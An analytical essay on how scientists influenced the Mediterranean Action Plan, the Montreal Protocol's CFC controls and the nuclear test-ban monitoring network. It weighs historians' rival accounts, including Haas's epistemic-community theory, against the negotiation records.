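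Aid may also explain the southern countries' support. Skjærseth, whose work Frantzi summarises, points out that the plan gave poorer states training and monitoring equipment, mostly paid for by UNEP. It also gave countries in conflict a way to build diplomatic ties. Algeria or Egypt could have wanted these benefits without accepting the scientists' views about pollution.

Costly changes in domestic policy would be better evidence of persuasion than attendance at meetings. Haas says that such changes took place, but Skjærseth found that governments reported too little for anyone to estimate how far polluters had changed their behaviour. France and Italy already had to follow European Community environmental law, as did Greece after it joined in 1981. Community law is a simpler explanation for similar rules in these three countries, so the similarity is weak evidence of the Mediterranean network's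 influence. Changes in Algeria and Egypt are more informative because neither country belonged to the Community.

A related objection is that agreement among the region's scientists may partly have reflected northern priorities. European laboratories had most of the region's expertise when MED POL began, and newer laboratories in the south depended on outside training and equipment. UNEP reduced this imbalance by favouring the countries with the fewest resources, but it could not remove it entirely, because training passes on the teachers' ideas about what is worth measuring along with their methods.

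### After the treaties entered into force

In 2000, Kütting argued that Haas and others had confused two kinds of success. An agreement is institutionally effective if states cooperate and change their behaviour, and environmentally effective if it prevents or repairs damage to the environment. She accepted that the plan had kept hostile neighbours talking, but thought it had done little for the sea. The first two protocols, for example, covered dumping and accidental spills but not the oil that tankers routinely discharge. A global shipping treaty dealt with those discharges, but by her count eight Mediterranean states had not signed it.

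This does not refute Haas's history, since his main question was whether governments changed their policies. Scientists can have a large influence on an agreement that then achieves little. Kütting challenges his history more directly when she argues that governments did not act on MED POL's results and that they "imported" most of the plan's science-related policies, including the lists in the 1980 protocol, from other agreements. The Commission's account of the negotiations supports her on the lists. She goes too far in saying that governments did not act on MED POL's results, given the thirteen common measures.

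She also writes that regular reviews had not led to any amendment of the land-based protocol, but UNEP's *Protocol for the Protection of the Mediterranean Sea against Pollution* records that the parties amended it on 7 March 1996. The new version did not enter into force until May 2006. It names twelve organohalogen substances or groups, including DDT and PCBs, and thirty sectors of activity that deserve priority. It still has no specific deadlines for eliminating the substances.

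Frantzi re-examined the plan three decades after its creation. She first asked people who worked with it what would make it effective, and found four different views. For instance, some judged it mainly by how countries carried out their legal duties, and others by public participation. Haas, Skjærseth and Kütting may therefore disagree partly because they judge the plan by different standards.

She then tested whether scientists still drove its work, using MED POL's data, official documents and 25 interviews. The data were too sparse to show whether the sea had become cleaner. Of the 812 stations that monitored metals and other trace elements between 1974 and 1993, 727 made fewer than 25 observations each. One of the two best mercury records, from the Haifa laboratory, had 98 measurements in one species of fish over six years. The best PCB record, from a laboratory in Madrid, had 16 measurements.

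Monitoring remained patchy. Only eleven countries signed monitoring agreements with MED POL between 1999 and 2004, and some others ran their own programmes without reporting the results. Scientists told Frantzi that the convention had no permanent scientific advisory board, unlike the conventions for the Baltic and the north-east Atlantic. One interviewee said that "the gap between scientifically correct and politically acceptable is huge".

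Policy went ahead without good monitoring data. In 1997 the parties adopted a programme with the targets that the 1980 protocol had lacked. They were to halve releases of mercury, cadmium and lead by 2005 and phase them out as far as possible by 2025. To set a baseline, each country estimated its releases for 2003. Measurements were usually missing, and in those cases officials multiplied the amount of an activity by a standard figure for the pollution it causes. This was still technical work, but it made little use of the regional monitoring network that UNEP had built.

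Frantzi concludes that Haas's theory explains the creation of the plan but not its later operation. Her evidence is much stronger on the plan's operation, because her interviews concerned how it worked in practice. She took the history of the 1970s negotiations largely from Haas, so her agreement with him about the plan's origins is not independent confirmation.

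## The ozone treaties: rival histories of one negotiation

Most of what later writers know about the Mediterranean talks comes from Haas. The ozone talks have several historians, who disagree. UNEP has also published many of the drafts and meeting reports, so readers can compare each historian's explanation with the papers that delegates had in front of them.

Ozone, a form of oxygen, collects in a thin layer of the stratosphere roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up. There it absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents. They hardly react with anything, which made them safe to handle. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that, because nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, they drift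 up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone in a cycle of reactions that releases the chlorine again, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

### From a hypothesis to the Vienna Convention

Manufacturers disputed this for years, and Silva's 2025 article on the episode describes misinformation as well as resistance. Governments that acted chose different measures. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1980, European Community members agreed as a precaution to cap production capacity and cut the use of CFCs in sprays, according to a minister's answer in the British parliamentary record (Hansard, 1987).

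When treaty talks began, each side asked for an international version of its own rules. The Americans, Canadians and Nordic countries wanted everyone to ban CFC aerosol sprays, and the European Community wanted everyone to cap CFC production capacity. Both sides had the same scientific evidence, so the measures each had already paid for explain the deadlock better than any difference in knowledge.

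UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) shows that the group had instructions to keep working on a possible CFC protocol as well as a framework convention. Only the convention was ready in time. The Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985 commits its parties to protect people and the environment from the effects of ozone loss and to cooperate in research, but it does not limit any chemical.

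Two months later, Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". In early 1986, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), NASA, UNEP and several other agencies published a joint assessment of the ozone layer. Until then, governments had mostly relied on separate national reviews and could use one to dispute another.

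### The workshops and the Würzburg meeting

UNEP next held a two-part workshop on controlling CFCs, in Rome in May 1986 and in Leesburg, Virginia, that September. Richard Benedick, the US State Department official who chaired the Leesburg part, told participants they were there to exchange views, not to negotiate. UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986) summarises the papers. John Hoffman of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculated that keeping ozone loss to 1 or 2 percent would require emissions below their 1980 level. James Hammitt of the Rand Corporation found that early controls were worth their cost if serious depletion was likely, but that waiting was cheaper if it was not. A speaker for Europe's aerosol industry wanted a panel of scientists to set a maximum safe limit. Participants discussed how hard it would be to set such a limit, and the treaty never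 included one.

Formal negotiations opened in Geneva in December 1986. At the second session, in February 1987, the delegations all accepted controls on CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most widely used CFCs, but disagreed about nearly everything else. The chairman, the Austrian diplomat Winfried Lang, drafted an article with a freeze followed by a cut of 10 to 50 percent, and marked the figures as illustrative. American delegates circulated an analysis of the options, but it came from a single model, and other delegations could not tell how far to trust it.

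UNEP therefore brought seven modellers from Belgium, Britain, Norway and the United States to Würzburg in West Germany on 9 and 10 April to compare their results for scenarios that the EPA had built around Lang's draft. According to UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments of Ozone Layer Change* (1987), a freeze on CFC-11 and CFC-12 alone, with a fifth of developed countries' use outside the treaty, would lead to ozone losses of 6.1 to 10.2 percent by 2050. A worldwide freeze on all the main chemicals would keep the loss below 2 percent.

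The modellers added strong warnings that their models agreed partly because they treated the chemistry in similar ways, and that nobody had adequately checked any of them against the real atmosphere. They also warned that the largest uncertainty was the choice of scenario. Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's executive director, included few of these warnings when he addressed the negotiators at the end of the month. He told them that nobody could still oppose regulation on the ground that scientists disagreed.

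### How Article 3 weighs the chemicals

The clearest scientific contribution to the treaty is a set of numbers called ozone-depleting potentials. A chemical's potential is the ozone loss that one kilogram of it causes, divided by the loss from one kilogram of CFC-11. It depends on how much chlorine or bromine the chemical contains, how long it lasts in the atmosphere and how efficiently it destroys ozone in the stratosphere.

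At the third session, in Geneva in late April, a scientific working group recommended a value for each chemical. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on that session includes the group's table, and the treaty's Annex A has the same figures. The treaty originally listed only the value for halon-2402, a bromine compound used in fire extinguishers, as "to be determined". The parties set it at 6.0 at their first meeting (UNEP, *Decision I/9*).

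Article 3, as printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), requires each party to multiply its tonnage of each chemical by that chemical's ozone-depleting potential. The party then adds up the results within each of two groups, the five CFCs and the three halons.

Suppose a country used 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986. Its total is 100 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8 = 140 weighted tonnes, so a 50 percent cut leaves it with 70. It can keep all its CFC-113, which counts as 40, and reduce CFC-11 to 30 tonnes, or it can give up CFC-113 and use 70 tonnes of CFC-11. In effect, the treaty lets it exchange one tonne of CFC-11 for 1.25 tonnes of CFC-113.

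Counting the chemicals in combination was useful to negotiators because countries depended on different ones. A country whose electronics firms cleaned their products with CFC-113 could make its first cuts in sprays or foams, and delegates did not have to agree on which uses mattered most. Tolba called the decision a major advance.

Negotiators also changed the formula. In UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987), written that July, Article 3 adds all the controlled chemicals together. A country that gave up one tonne of halon-1301, with an ozone-depletion potential of 10, could therefore have used ten more tonnes of CFC-11. The final text prevents this by totalling each group separately. The scientists had called their halon values provisional, which would have been a good reason for the change. But the treaty also sets a weaker limit for halons than for CFCs, and separate limits need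 separate totals.

The other half of the calculation has little to do with atmospheric science. The Community wanted to control production because a few factories are easier to check than millions of users. The United States preferred to count what each country used, which it called "adjusted production". The treaty limits both production and "consumption", defined as production plus imports minus exports. It also lets producers exceed their production limits by 10 percent, and later 15 percent, partly to supply developing countries.

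### Which chemicals the treaty covered

The scientists also influenced the list of controlled chemicals. In April the Community's representative warned that its offer applied only to CFC-11 and CFC-12. The scientific working group answered that replacing these with similar CFCs would not protect the ozone layer, and advised governments to regulate all the long-lived, fully halogenated chemicals as a group. The treaty covers five CFCs, including two that industry made only in very small amounts at the time.

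The treaty's list was still shorter than the scientists' table. Methyl chloroform, a solvent, had a low ozone-depletion potential of 0.1, but industry made about 550 million kilograms a year, equal to 55 million weighted kilograms. The table's figures for halon-1211 give only 30 million, yet the original treaty covered the halon and omitted the solvent. One legal reason, which a delegate pointed out, was that UNEP's mandate extended only to fully halogenated CFCs. Tolba had to seek a wider mandate even to discuss halons. The parties added methyl chloroform in 1990.

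### Why the cut was 50 percent

The 1987 treaty, often described as a 50 percent cut, had three stages: a freeze at 1986 levels, a 20 percent cut and then a 50 percent cut. It only froze halons. The 50 percent figure developed over seven months.

| 1987 | Text or proposal | What follows a freeze on CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| February | Lang's draft | A cut of 10 to 50 percent, as an illustration |
| April | Tolba's opening proposal | Cuts of 20 percent every two years, reaching zero by 2000 |
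| April | European Community | A cut of 20 percent, then reviews |
| April | Tolba's text after private consultations | A cut of 20 percent, and perhaps another 30 |
| July | Draft for the Montreal conference | A cut of 20 percent, then 50 percent in total after eight or ten years |
| September | The treaty | A cut of 20 percent from July 1993 and 50 percent from July 1998 |

No scientific paper in this record recommends 50 percent. The Würzburg modellers tested cuts of 25 and 50 percent because Lang's range already included them, and found that ozone would still decline under every strategy they examined. The 50 percent figure first appears as a total in the July draft, combining the Community's 20 percent with the 30 percent that other governments had wanted to add. According to a footnote in that draft, Tolba inserted all the figures in the article after informal talks in Brussels.

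The Community's representative openly explained its 20 percent figure as the strictest control that the largest possible number of countries could accept. He said Lang's draft had greatly helped the Community to re-examine its position. His statement, as UNEP recorded it, did not mention the models. The United States wanted to keep cutting until CFCs were used only where no substitute existed, and Switzerland proposed a 50 percent cut within five years. The result lies between these positions, as bargaining theory predicts.

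However, the models did bear on the question of how many countries would take part. If developed countries halved their use but a fifth of that use escaped control, world emissions of CFC-11 still rose from 298 million kilograms in 1985 to 844 million in 2050. If all developed countries complied with the halving, the 2050 figure was 657 million. If they only froze their use and the same fifth escaped control, it was 990 million. Bringing in the last fifth therefore reduced 2050 emissions somewhat more than moving from a freeze to a halving. This gave some support to the Community's argument that a strict treaty would be pointless if large producers stayed out, although the figures depend on the EPA's growth assumptions, which European manufacturers disputed.

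The modellers had found their projections extremely sensitive to growth in developing countries, but negotiators gave those countries more generous terms than these results would suggest. The July draft offered a delay of five or ten years to countries using less than 0.1 or 0.2 kilograms of the chemicals per person. The final treaty gave developing countries ten years and raised the threshold to 0.3 kilograms.

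### Haas's network and Litfin's brokers

In *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas credits an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials with influencing both the timing and strictness of CFC controls. Its members gathered information and took it to governments and manufacturers. He thinks their most important influence was on the US government and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, because these two then changed the situation for everyone else.

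There is good evidence that the network had access to the negotiations, and few networks have had members at so many of the important meetings. A chart based on his work, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists Molina, Rowland and Farman, but also Robert Watson of NASA, one of the seven modellers at Würzburg, and Benedick, who chaired at Leesburg and then led the American delegation.

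Benedick's place on the list raises the circularity problem again, since he was both a member of the community and the chief American negotiator. Haas would reply that officials joined because the evidence persuaded them. Testing this would require knowing what Benedick and his superiors thought before the scientists reached them, but the conference papers begin too late to show it.

West Germany supports Haas's argument better. It had large CFC producers, yet its delegate said in April that the accumulated science justified severe worldwide restrictions even though nobody had strictly proved the link to human health. A government that followed only its manufacturers' interests would have taken the British line. But public opinion may have mattered as much as expert advice, because West German voters had become unusually concerned about the environment.

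In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), Litfin gives the main role to knowledge brokers, and EPA analysts such as Hoffman are good examples. They designed the scenarios at Würzburg and so decided what the modellers compared, a choice the modellers said mattered more than any other uncertainty. Tolba is another example, because in his speech he turned a qualified finding about computer models into an argument against delay.

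Litfin also argues that negotiators kept the Antarctic hole out of the formal talks because nobody could yet explain it, but that it still made them more willing to act as a precaution. The first claim is nearly right. None of the Würzburg scenarios was designed to account for the hole, and the April scientific group's conclusions don't mention it. But UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on the second session records that Argentina's delegate mentioned it in a full meeting in February, saying the depletion reached almost to his country's southern border.

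The second half is harder to prove because delegates did not acknowledge the influence it describes, and the best evidence for it is indirect. The US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual global ozone loss from about 16 percent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984. If governments had followed only the models, they should have been keener on a treaty in 1979 than in 1987. Something else had made them more cautious, and the obvious candidates are the ozone hole and the rapid growth in CFC sales.

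Proof that CFCs had caused the ozone hole came too late to affect the text. The July draft already contained the 50 percent cut. *Protocol expected to help save ozone* (The Press, 4 August 1987) reported that NASA was going to fly a research plane into the hole, and NASA announced its first results two weeks after the signing in Montreal.

### Costs, substitutes and DuPont

Some delegates pointed to the harm their own countries would suffer, as Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's theory of damage and costs would predict. Australia's representative cited his country's high rate of skin cancer, and Norway's stressed that losses would be greatest at high latitudes.

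The theory's argument about costs does not fit Europe well. The United States had already given up most CFC sprays, the easiest use to replace, so further cuts would fall on refrigeration, foams and solvents. Community countries still used large amounts of CFCs in sprays and could have met a 20 percent target fairly cheaply. Yet the United States pressed for deep cuts and the Community resisted. The theory fits better if a country's costs include lost exports, because European producers sold much of their output abroad, but then it explains national positions by the interests of a few firms.

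Those firms were close to the talks. In February the American delegate complained that other countries had industry representatives on their delegations. According to Hansard, a British minister told Parliament that his department had kept in close touch with CFC and halon companies during the negotiation. Glas, who worked in DuPont's Freon division, published his own account of the December 1986 session.

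DuPont announced its support for international limits in September 1986, a year before the treaty. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that it saw a commercial advantage in controls, which would create a market for expensive substitutes that it was well placed to make. In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), Falkner questions the usual view that regulation forces companies to innovate, and emphasises how much governments depended on the firms that controlled the technology.

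DuPont's next decision helps separate commercial motives from scientific ones. In early March 1988, its chairman refused three US senators' request that the company stop making CFCs. On 15 March, an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. Its substitutes cannot have improved much in three weeks, so the new findings must have affected at least the timing. But the company already faced a 50 percent cut, which made a full withdrawal much less costly than it would have been in 1986.

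The economist Scott Barrett focuses on why so many countries joined. He draws on EPA estimates that the United States would gain far more than it spent even if it acted alone, and he argues that trade restrictions then made it costly for other countries to stay out. Article 4 fits his account well, since it requires members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year and provides for later bans on products that contain them. Trade and legal specialists drafted these clauses and checked them against world trade rules.

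Barrett's estimates of benefit themselves depend on scientific work. They start from a model of ozone loss and add calculations such as Hoffman's, presented at Leesburg, that each 1 percent of ozone lost would cause 20,000 extra skin cancers a year in the United States. Several experts there doubted that anyone could balance costs against such uncertain benefits. By choosing what to count and multiply, the analysts helped determine what the United States saw as its interest.

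### Tightening the limits after 1987

Delegates could settle for 50 percent partly because they expected to revise the figure later. In February 1987 the scientific working group had recommended a major assessment every four years by 150 to 200 scientists, with a short summary for policymakers. Article 6 adopts that interval, requiring the parties to review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each review.

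Article 2 then lets the parties adjust the treaty in response to the panels' reports. Any proposed adjustment must reach the other parties six months before the meeting that decides on it. The parties try for consensus, but as a last resort two thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment if they account for at least half of the parties' total consumption. It binds every party six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it. The procedure covers only chemicals already in the treaty, so adding a new one still takes an amendment and ratification.

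The parties soon used the procedure to move the 50 percent cut, which had taken so much bargaining, from July 1998 to January 1995, according to an adjustment printed in a compendium by the Marine Mammal Commission. They went further in Copenhagen in November 1992, and the *Montreal Protocol Handbook* gives 22 September 1993 as the date those adjustments took effect for all parties. Developed countries had to stop using CFCs by the end of 1995 and developing countries by 2010, according to SARDC's *Summary of Montreal Protocol Control Measures*.

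Edward Parson, whose 2003 history draws on interviews and archives, thinks assessments mattered at both stages. Before 1987, a single authoritative review narrowed what governments could plausibly dispute. After 1987, he credits mainly the technical panels, where engineers from companies that made or used the chemicals worked out which uses they could replace and how soon. The engineers knew things that no ministry knew, and in return for their help, their firms got early information about substitutes.

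A late change in Article 6 made this possible. The July draft provided for one panel of scientific experts, but the final text calls for "panels of experts" in scientific, environmental, technical and economic fields. The parties set up these panels at their first meeting in 1989. In June 1991, they gave the technology and economics panels stronger mandates to consider a phase-out by 1997 (Hansard 1991). Seventeen months later, the parties agreed on an even earlier date.

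This order of events supports Parson, but new evidence of ozone loss outside the polar regions also appeared in 1991, so the panels may not have been the only influence. The official texts do not show how much the assessments influenced the parties. InforMEA's *Decision IX/1* stated that the parties acted "on the basis of the assessments" when they adopted further adjustments in 1997, but the treaty required them to proceed on that basis whatever their reasons. Panel members from industry could also have had an interest in particular answers, for instance if their employer sold a substitute. Parson's account is most convincing on what was technically possible, where governments had few other sources of advice.

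The parties have revised the scientific values much more slowly than the deadlines. A note in Annex A provides for periodic review of the ozone-depleting potentials. The factsheet *ODP values* (2016) compares the treaty's figures with those in later WMO assessments, and some of the estimates have changed considerably.

| Chemical | Two models at Würzburg | Scientists in April 1987 | Treaty | WMO assessment, 2014 |
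|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 1 and 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| CFC-12 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| CFC-113 | 0.84 and 0.78 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| Halon-1301 | 8 and 11.4 | 10 | 10.0 | 15.2 |

The parties did change one value, lowering methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6, as *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* shows. The old values for CFCs and halons probably did little harm, because once the limit on a group is zero, a country must stop using every chemical in it, whatever its relative weight.

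The parties took almost thirty years to act on a concern that scientists raised in 1987 about substitutes for CFCs. The April table listed one possible substitute, 134a, with an ozone-depleting potential of zero. The same scientists asked UNEP to measure how much each substitute would warm the climate before judging it acceptable. Industry adopted 134a and similar hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) on a large scale, but the parties did not agree to limit them until the Kigali Amendment of 2016. Because HFCs do not destroy ozone, the amended Article 3 weights them by global warming potential instead, and *The Montreal Protocol* (2019) prints these values beside the old ones for CFCs.

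The assessments continue every four years, and 2026 is an assessment year. The encyclopedia entry *Montreal Protocol* gives projections that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in much of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery* (Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, 2025) credits the treaty with this recovery and with delaying climate tipping points. Its lead author, Stephen Andersen, is hardly detached, since he presented a paper on the costs of controls at Leesburg in 1986 and later helped to lead the technology panel.

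## The nuclear test ban: comparing the seismologists' designs with the treaty

The ozone negotiators received most of their scientific figures in the months before they signed, but seismologists had much longer to prepare for a ban on nuclear tests. An official international group of seismologists designed a worldwide monitoring network in 1978, then tested and revised it until governments adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Because the group wrote down its plans so early, readers can compare them with the treaty to see what governments kept, changed or added.

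The treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. Most of the official text, CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2022), concerns verification, the means by which parties check that others keep a treaty. (The CTBTO is the organisation in Vienna that will run the treaty once it enters into force.)

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An underground nuclear explosion sends out waves that seismometers, the instruments that record earthquakes, can detect thousands of kilometres away. *Seismology and CTBT Verification* divides monitoring into three steps: detecting signals and grouping those from the same event, estimating where the event happened, and identifying it as an earthquake or an explosion.

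Even the first step was difficult in the 1950s. In September 1957 the United States set off Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton device (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT), in Nevada. It was the first nuclear explosion to be fully contained underground. The US Atomic Energy Commission said the signals had reached only 400 kilometres, then raised this to 3,700 because of a recording from Alaska. But Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, point out that the Alaskan recording contains many other signals of similar size from the same 24 hours. About ten earthquakes a day worldwide produce waves as strong as Rainier's.

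Seismologists first relied on the direction of the ground's initial movement to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so every distant station should record an upward first movement. An earthquake's waves form a strongly asymmetric pattern, as *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* explains, so the ground moves down first at some stations. Background noise can hide this first movement when the signal is weak. Anyone running a station can also reverse the reading by switching a few wires, so Western experts did not want to depend on stations run by the country they were monitoring.

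Seismologists express the size of an event as a magnitude, and each increase of one means ten times as much ground motion. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so a network that has to detect weaker explosions also records more earthquakes that analysts have to rule out.

### The 1958 conference and the network nobody built

In the late 1950s the Soviet Union wanted to ban tests first and arrange monitoring later, while the United States wanted the reverse. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists work out a monitoring system before diplomats met. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that technical experts could not solve a political problem, but agreed in May 1958.

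Scientists from eight countries attended the Conference of Experts in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August, although Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, calls it "in effect" a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. Rainier was the only underground nuclear test the scientists could study.

The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to detect the sound of explosions in the atmosphere. Two young American physicists used the first-motion test instead. They calculated that it would take about 650 posts for five stations to record the first movement clearly in 90 percent of events of one kiloton or more. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts, each with about ten seismometers, which he thought would identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system based on his plan. The system's size therefore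 depended partly on calculation and partly on giving up the one-kiloton goal, because the Soviet Union would not have accepted 650 posts.

The agreement lasted about four months. In January 1959, American negotiators presented recordings of new underground tests in Nevada and said Penney's network would meet the 90 percent standard only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. American physicists also calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, perhaps reducing the signal by a factor of 300.

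Scientists from both sides met again in November and December 1959. Using verbatim records of these meetings, Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, shows that they disagreed about almost everything, including how to relate an explosion's energy to its magnitude. With *Y* as the yield in kilotons and *M* as the magnitude, their formulas were:

- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
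- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The two formulas give nearly the same magnitude for a 20-kiloton explosion, 4.95 and 5.07, but they differ more for a one-kiloton explosion, at 3.65 and 4.2. The Americans estimated that about 25,000 earthquakes a year are larger than a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets estimated 3,000. The choice of formula therefore helped decide whether a ban on small tests looked enforceable.

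Much of the difference came from which recordings each side trusted. The Soviet scientists left out stations roughly 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves, which gave them higher magnitudes. The Americans averaged all the readings. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the American team included both supporters and opponents of a test ban. He found no evidence that Washington had told its scientists to disagree or that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. The experts of 1959 lacked shared tests of validity, so they were not an epistemic community in Haas's sense.

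Later research did not fully support either side. An American seismologist told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s, according to Richards and Zavales, seismologists knew that the true number was about zero. American experiments in 1960 did confirm that cavities muffle explosions, though by less than a factor of 300.

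In 1960 both governments also accepted the idea of banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75. American experts thought this corresponded to about 20 kilotons. It later turned out to be about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main site the Soviet Union went on to use, because the rock there transmits seismic waves better. A treaty with this apparently neutral limit would have restricted Soviet tests about four times as tightly as American ones.

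The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on inspections either. The United States wanted twenty a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. In 1963 they and Britain settled for a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. Nobody built the 1958 network. Richards and Zavales estimate that it would have been about ten times as sensitive as the United States required in 1963.

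### Twenty years of preparation

Because of the dispute, the US Defense Department increased government funding for seismological research more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s, and a new American-built network of about 125 standard stations recorded earthquakes around the world. By 1969 seismologists from ten countries, four of them nuclear powers, could publish a joint assessment, SIPRI's *Seismic Methods for Monitoring Underground Explosions* (1969).

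Governments still had no permanent forum for such work. In *The GSE Story*, the Italian seismologist Console (2025) recalls how they got one. After experts met at the Geneva disarmament conference in July 1973, two young Swedish defence researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. They wanted a continuing group with a mandate from governments. Sweden submitted papers on the idea in March 1976, and on 22 July the conference created the Group of Scientific Experts. Its task was to specify a network of seismic stations, a way to exchange their data, and centres to process them.

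Johnson (2009) gives a more political reason in *Unfinished Business*, a history for the UN's disarmament research institute. Non-nuclear and non-aligned states insisted on the Group partly to answer opponents who said nobody could verify an underground ban.

Governments appointed the experts, and the Group decided by consensus. The Soviet Union missed the first session but later let the Group use five Soviet stations in calculations. France and China did not take part at first. The Group had only two chairmen in twenty years, both Swedish. Ulf Ericsson served until he died in 1982, and Dahlman succeeded him. Dahlman (2013) writes in his own account, *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, that this gave the work unusual continuity, because such bodies normally rotate the chair. He also writes that governments limited the Group to seismology "for political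 reasons".

The Group reported its first design in March 1978. NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that supplied the Group's scientific secretary, summarised it in *Work of the Seismological Expert Group Established by the United Nations* (1978). The design combined more than fifty observatories, an exchange of data over the world's weather-forecasting links, and special international data centres. Analysts at each station would read the arrival time and strength of each signal off the recording and send these few numbers by telex. Other countries could ask for the full recording if an event interested them.

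The Group ran three worldwide tests, mostly on natural earthquakes:

- **1984.** Seventy-five stations in 37 countries sent measurements to data centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington.
- **1991.** A similar number of countries took part. Stations also sent digital recordings of the waves themselves, and Canberra became the fourth data centre.
- **1995 to 2000.** Sixty countries took part, with 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations and a single data centre near Washington.

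The figures for the last test come from Dahlman. NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996) listed only 45 countries, 42 primary stations and 85 auxiliary stations after the first year. A UN report later that year gave 43 primary and 87 auxiliary stations, so the network was evidently still growing.

The second test led the Group to drop the idea of several centres and divide the stations into two tiers. Primary stations would send data continuously, and auxiliary stations only when the centre requested it. The third test showed that one centre could handle the load, but its stations covered the world unevenly, so the Group could confirm the network's predicted sensitivity only in well-covered regions. The Group also still had a lot of calibration to do before it could locate events on every continent to within 1,000 square kilometres, the largest area that the treaty allows inspectors to search.

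### The plans beside the treaty

The Group described its final concept to the negotiators in the UN's *Report of the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts* (1994) and repeated the main figures in its closing UN report of August 1996.

| | Group's design, 1978 | Group's plan, 1994 | Treaty, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main seismic stations | More than 50 | About 50 | 50 |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | No separate tier | 100 to 150 | 120 |
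| What stations send | Measurements, with full recordings on request | Continuous data from primary stations, data on request from auxiliary ones | As in the 1994 plan |
| Data centres | Several | One | One |
| Other kinds of station | None | None | 80 for radioactivity, 11 for underwater sound, 60 for low-frequency sound in air |

The treaty matches the 1994 plan very closely. Its protocol contains the rules for the network, and an annex to the protocol names every station. *Annex 1 to the Protocol*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the lists give each station's country, coordinates and type. Most of the primary stations that negotiators proposed were already sending data in the Group's third test.

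The treaty's 120 auxiliary stations fall within the range the Group had recommended, but negotiators did not simply copy a figure from its designs. In 1995 the Group's planners drew up networks of 75, 100, 130 and 150 auxiliary stations, according to NORSAR, and its evaluators compared how accurately each could locate an event.

Dahlman writes that the 1978 design is the basis of the treaty's monitoring system. That is true of the three main elements, but the design was less finished than this implies. The 1978 network would have sent a few numbers by telex to several centres, while the treaty's network sends continuous digital data to one. The similarity in station numbers, "more than 50" in the design and 50 in the treaty, is also weaker evidence than it seems, since Console reports that the 1969 study had already suggested 50 to 100. The treaty's resemblance to the 1994 plan is much harder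 to explain as a coincidence.

The Group's work appears almost entirely in the numbers and lists, one of the four places in the text. Article I, which sets the treaty's scope, bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It specifies no magnitude or minimum yield, and the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion.

### What governments settled themselves

Experts had designed the monitoring system to detect explosions of about one kiloton, and some delegates feared that the nuclear powers would treat this figure as permission to conduct smaller tests. Peter Marshall, the British seismologist who coordinated the technical talks, explained that one kiloton was a basis for planning and costing the network, not a legal threshold.

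The decision to ban even the smallest nuclear explosions came from Washington in 1995. Scientists at the US weapons laboratories wanted to keep some small tests, while an independent panel that included former weapons scientists advised that the country could do without them. According to Johnson, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary chose a complete ban mainly on principle and used the panel's arguments to defend it. Johnson compares these advisers with Haas's epistemic communities but thinks they were too divided to count as one.

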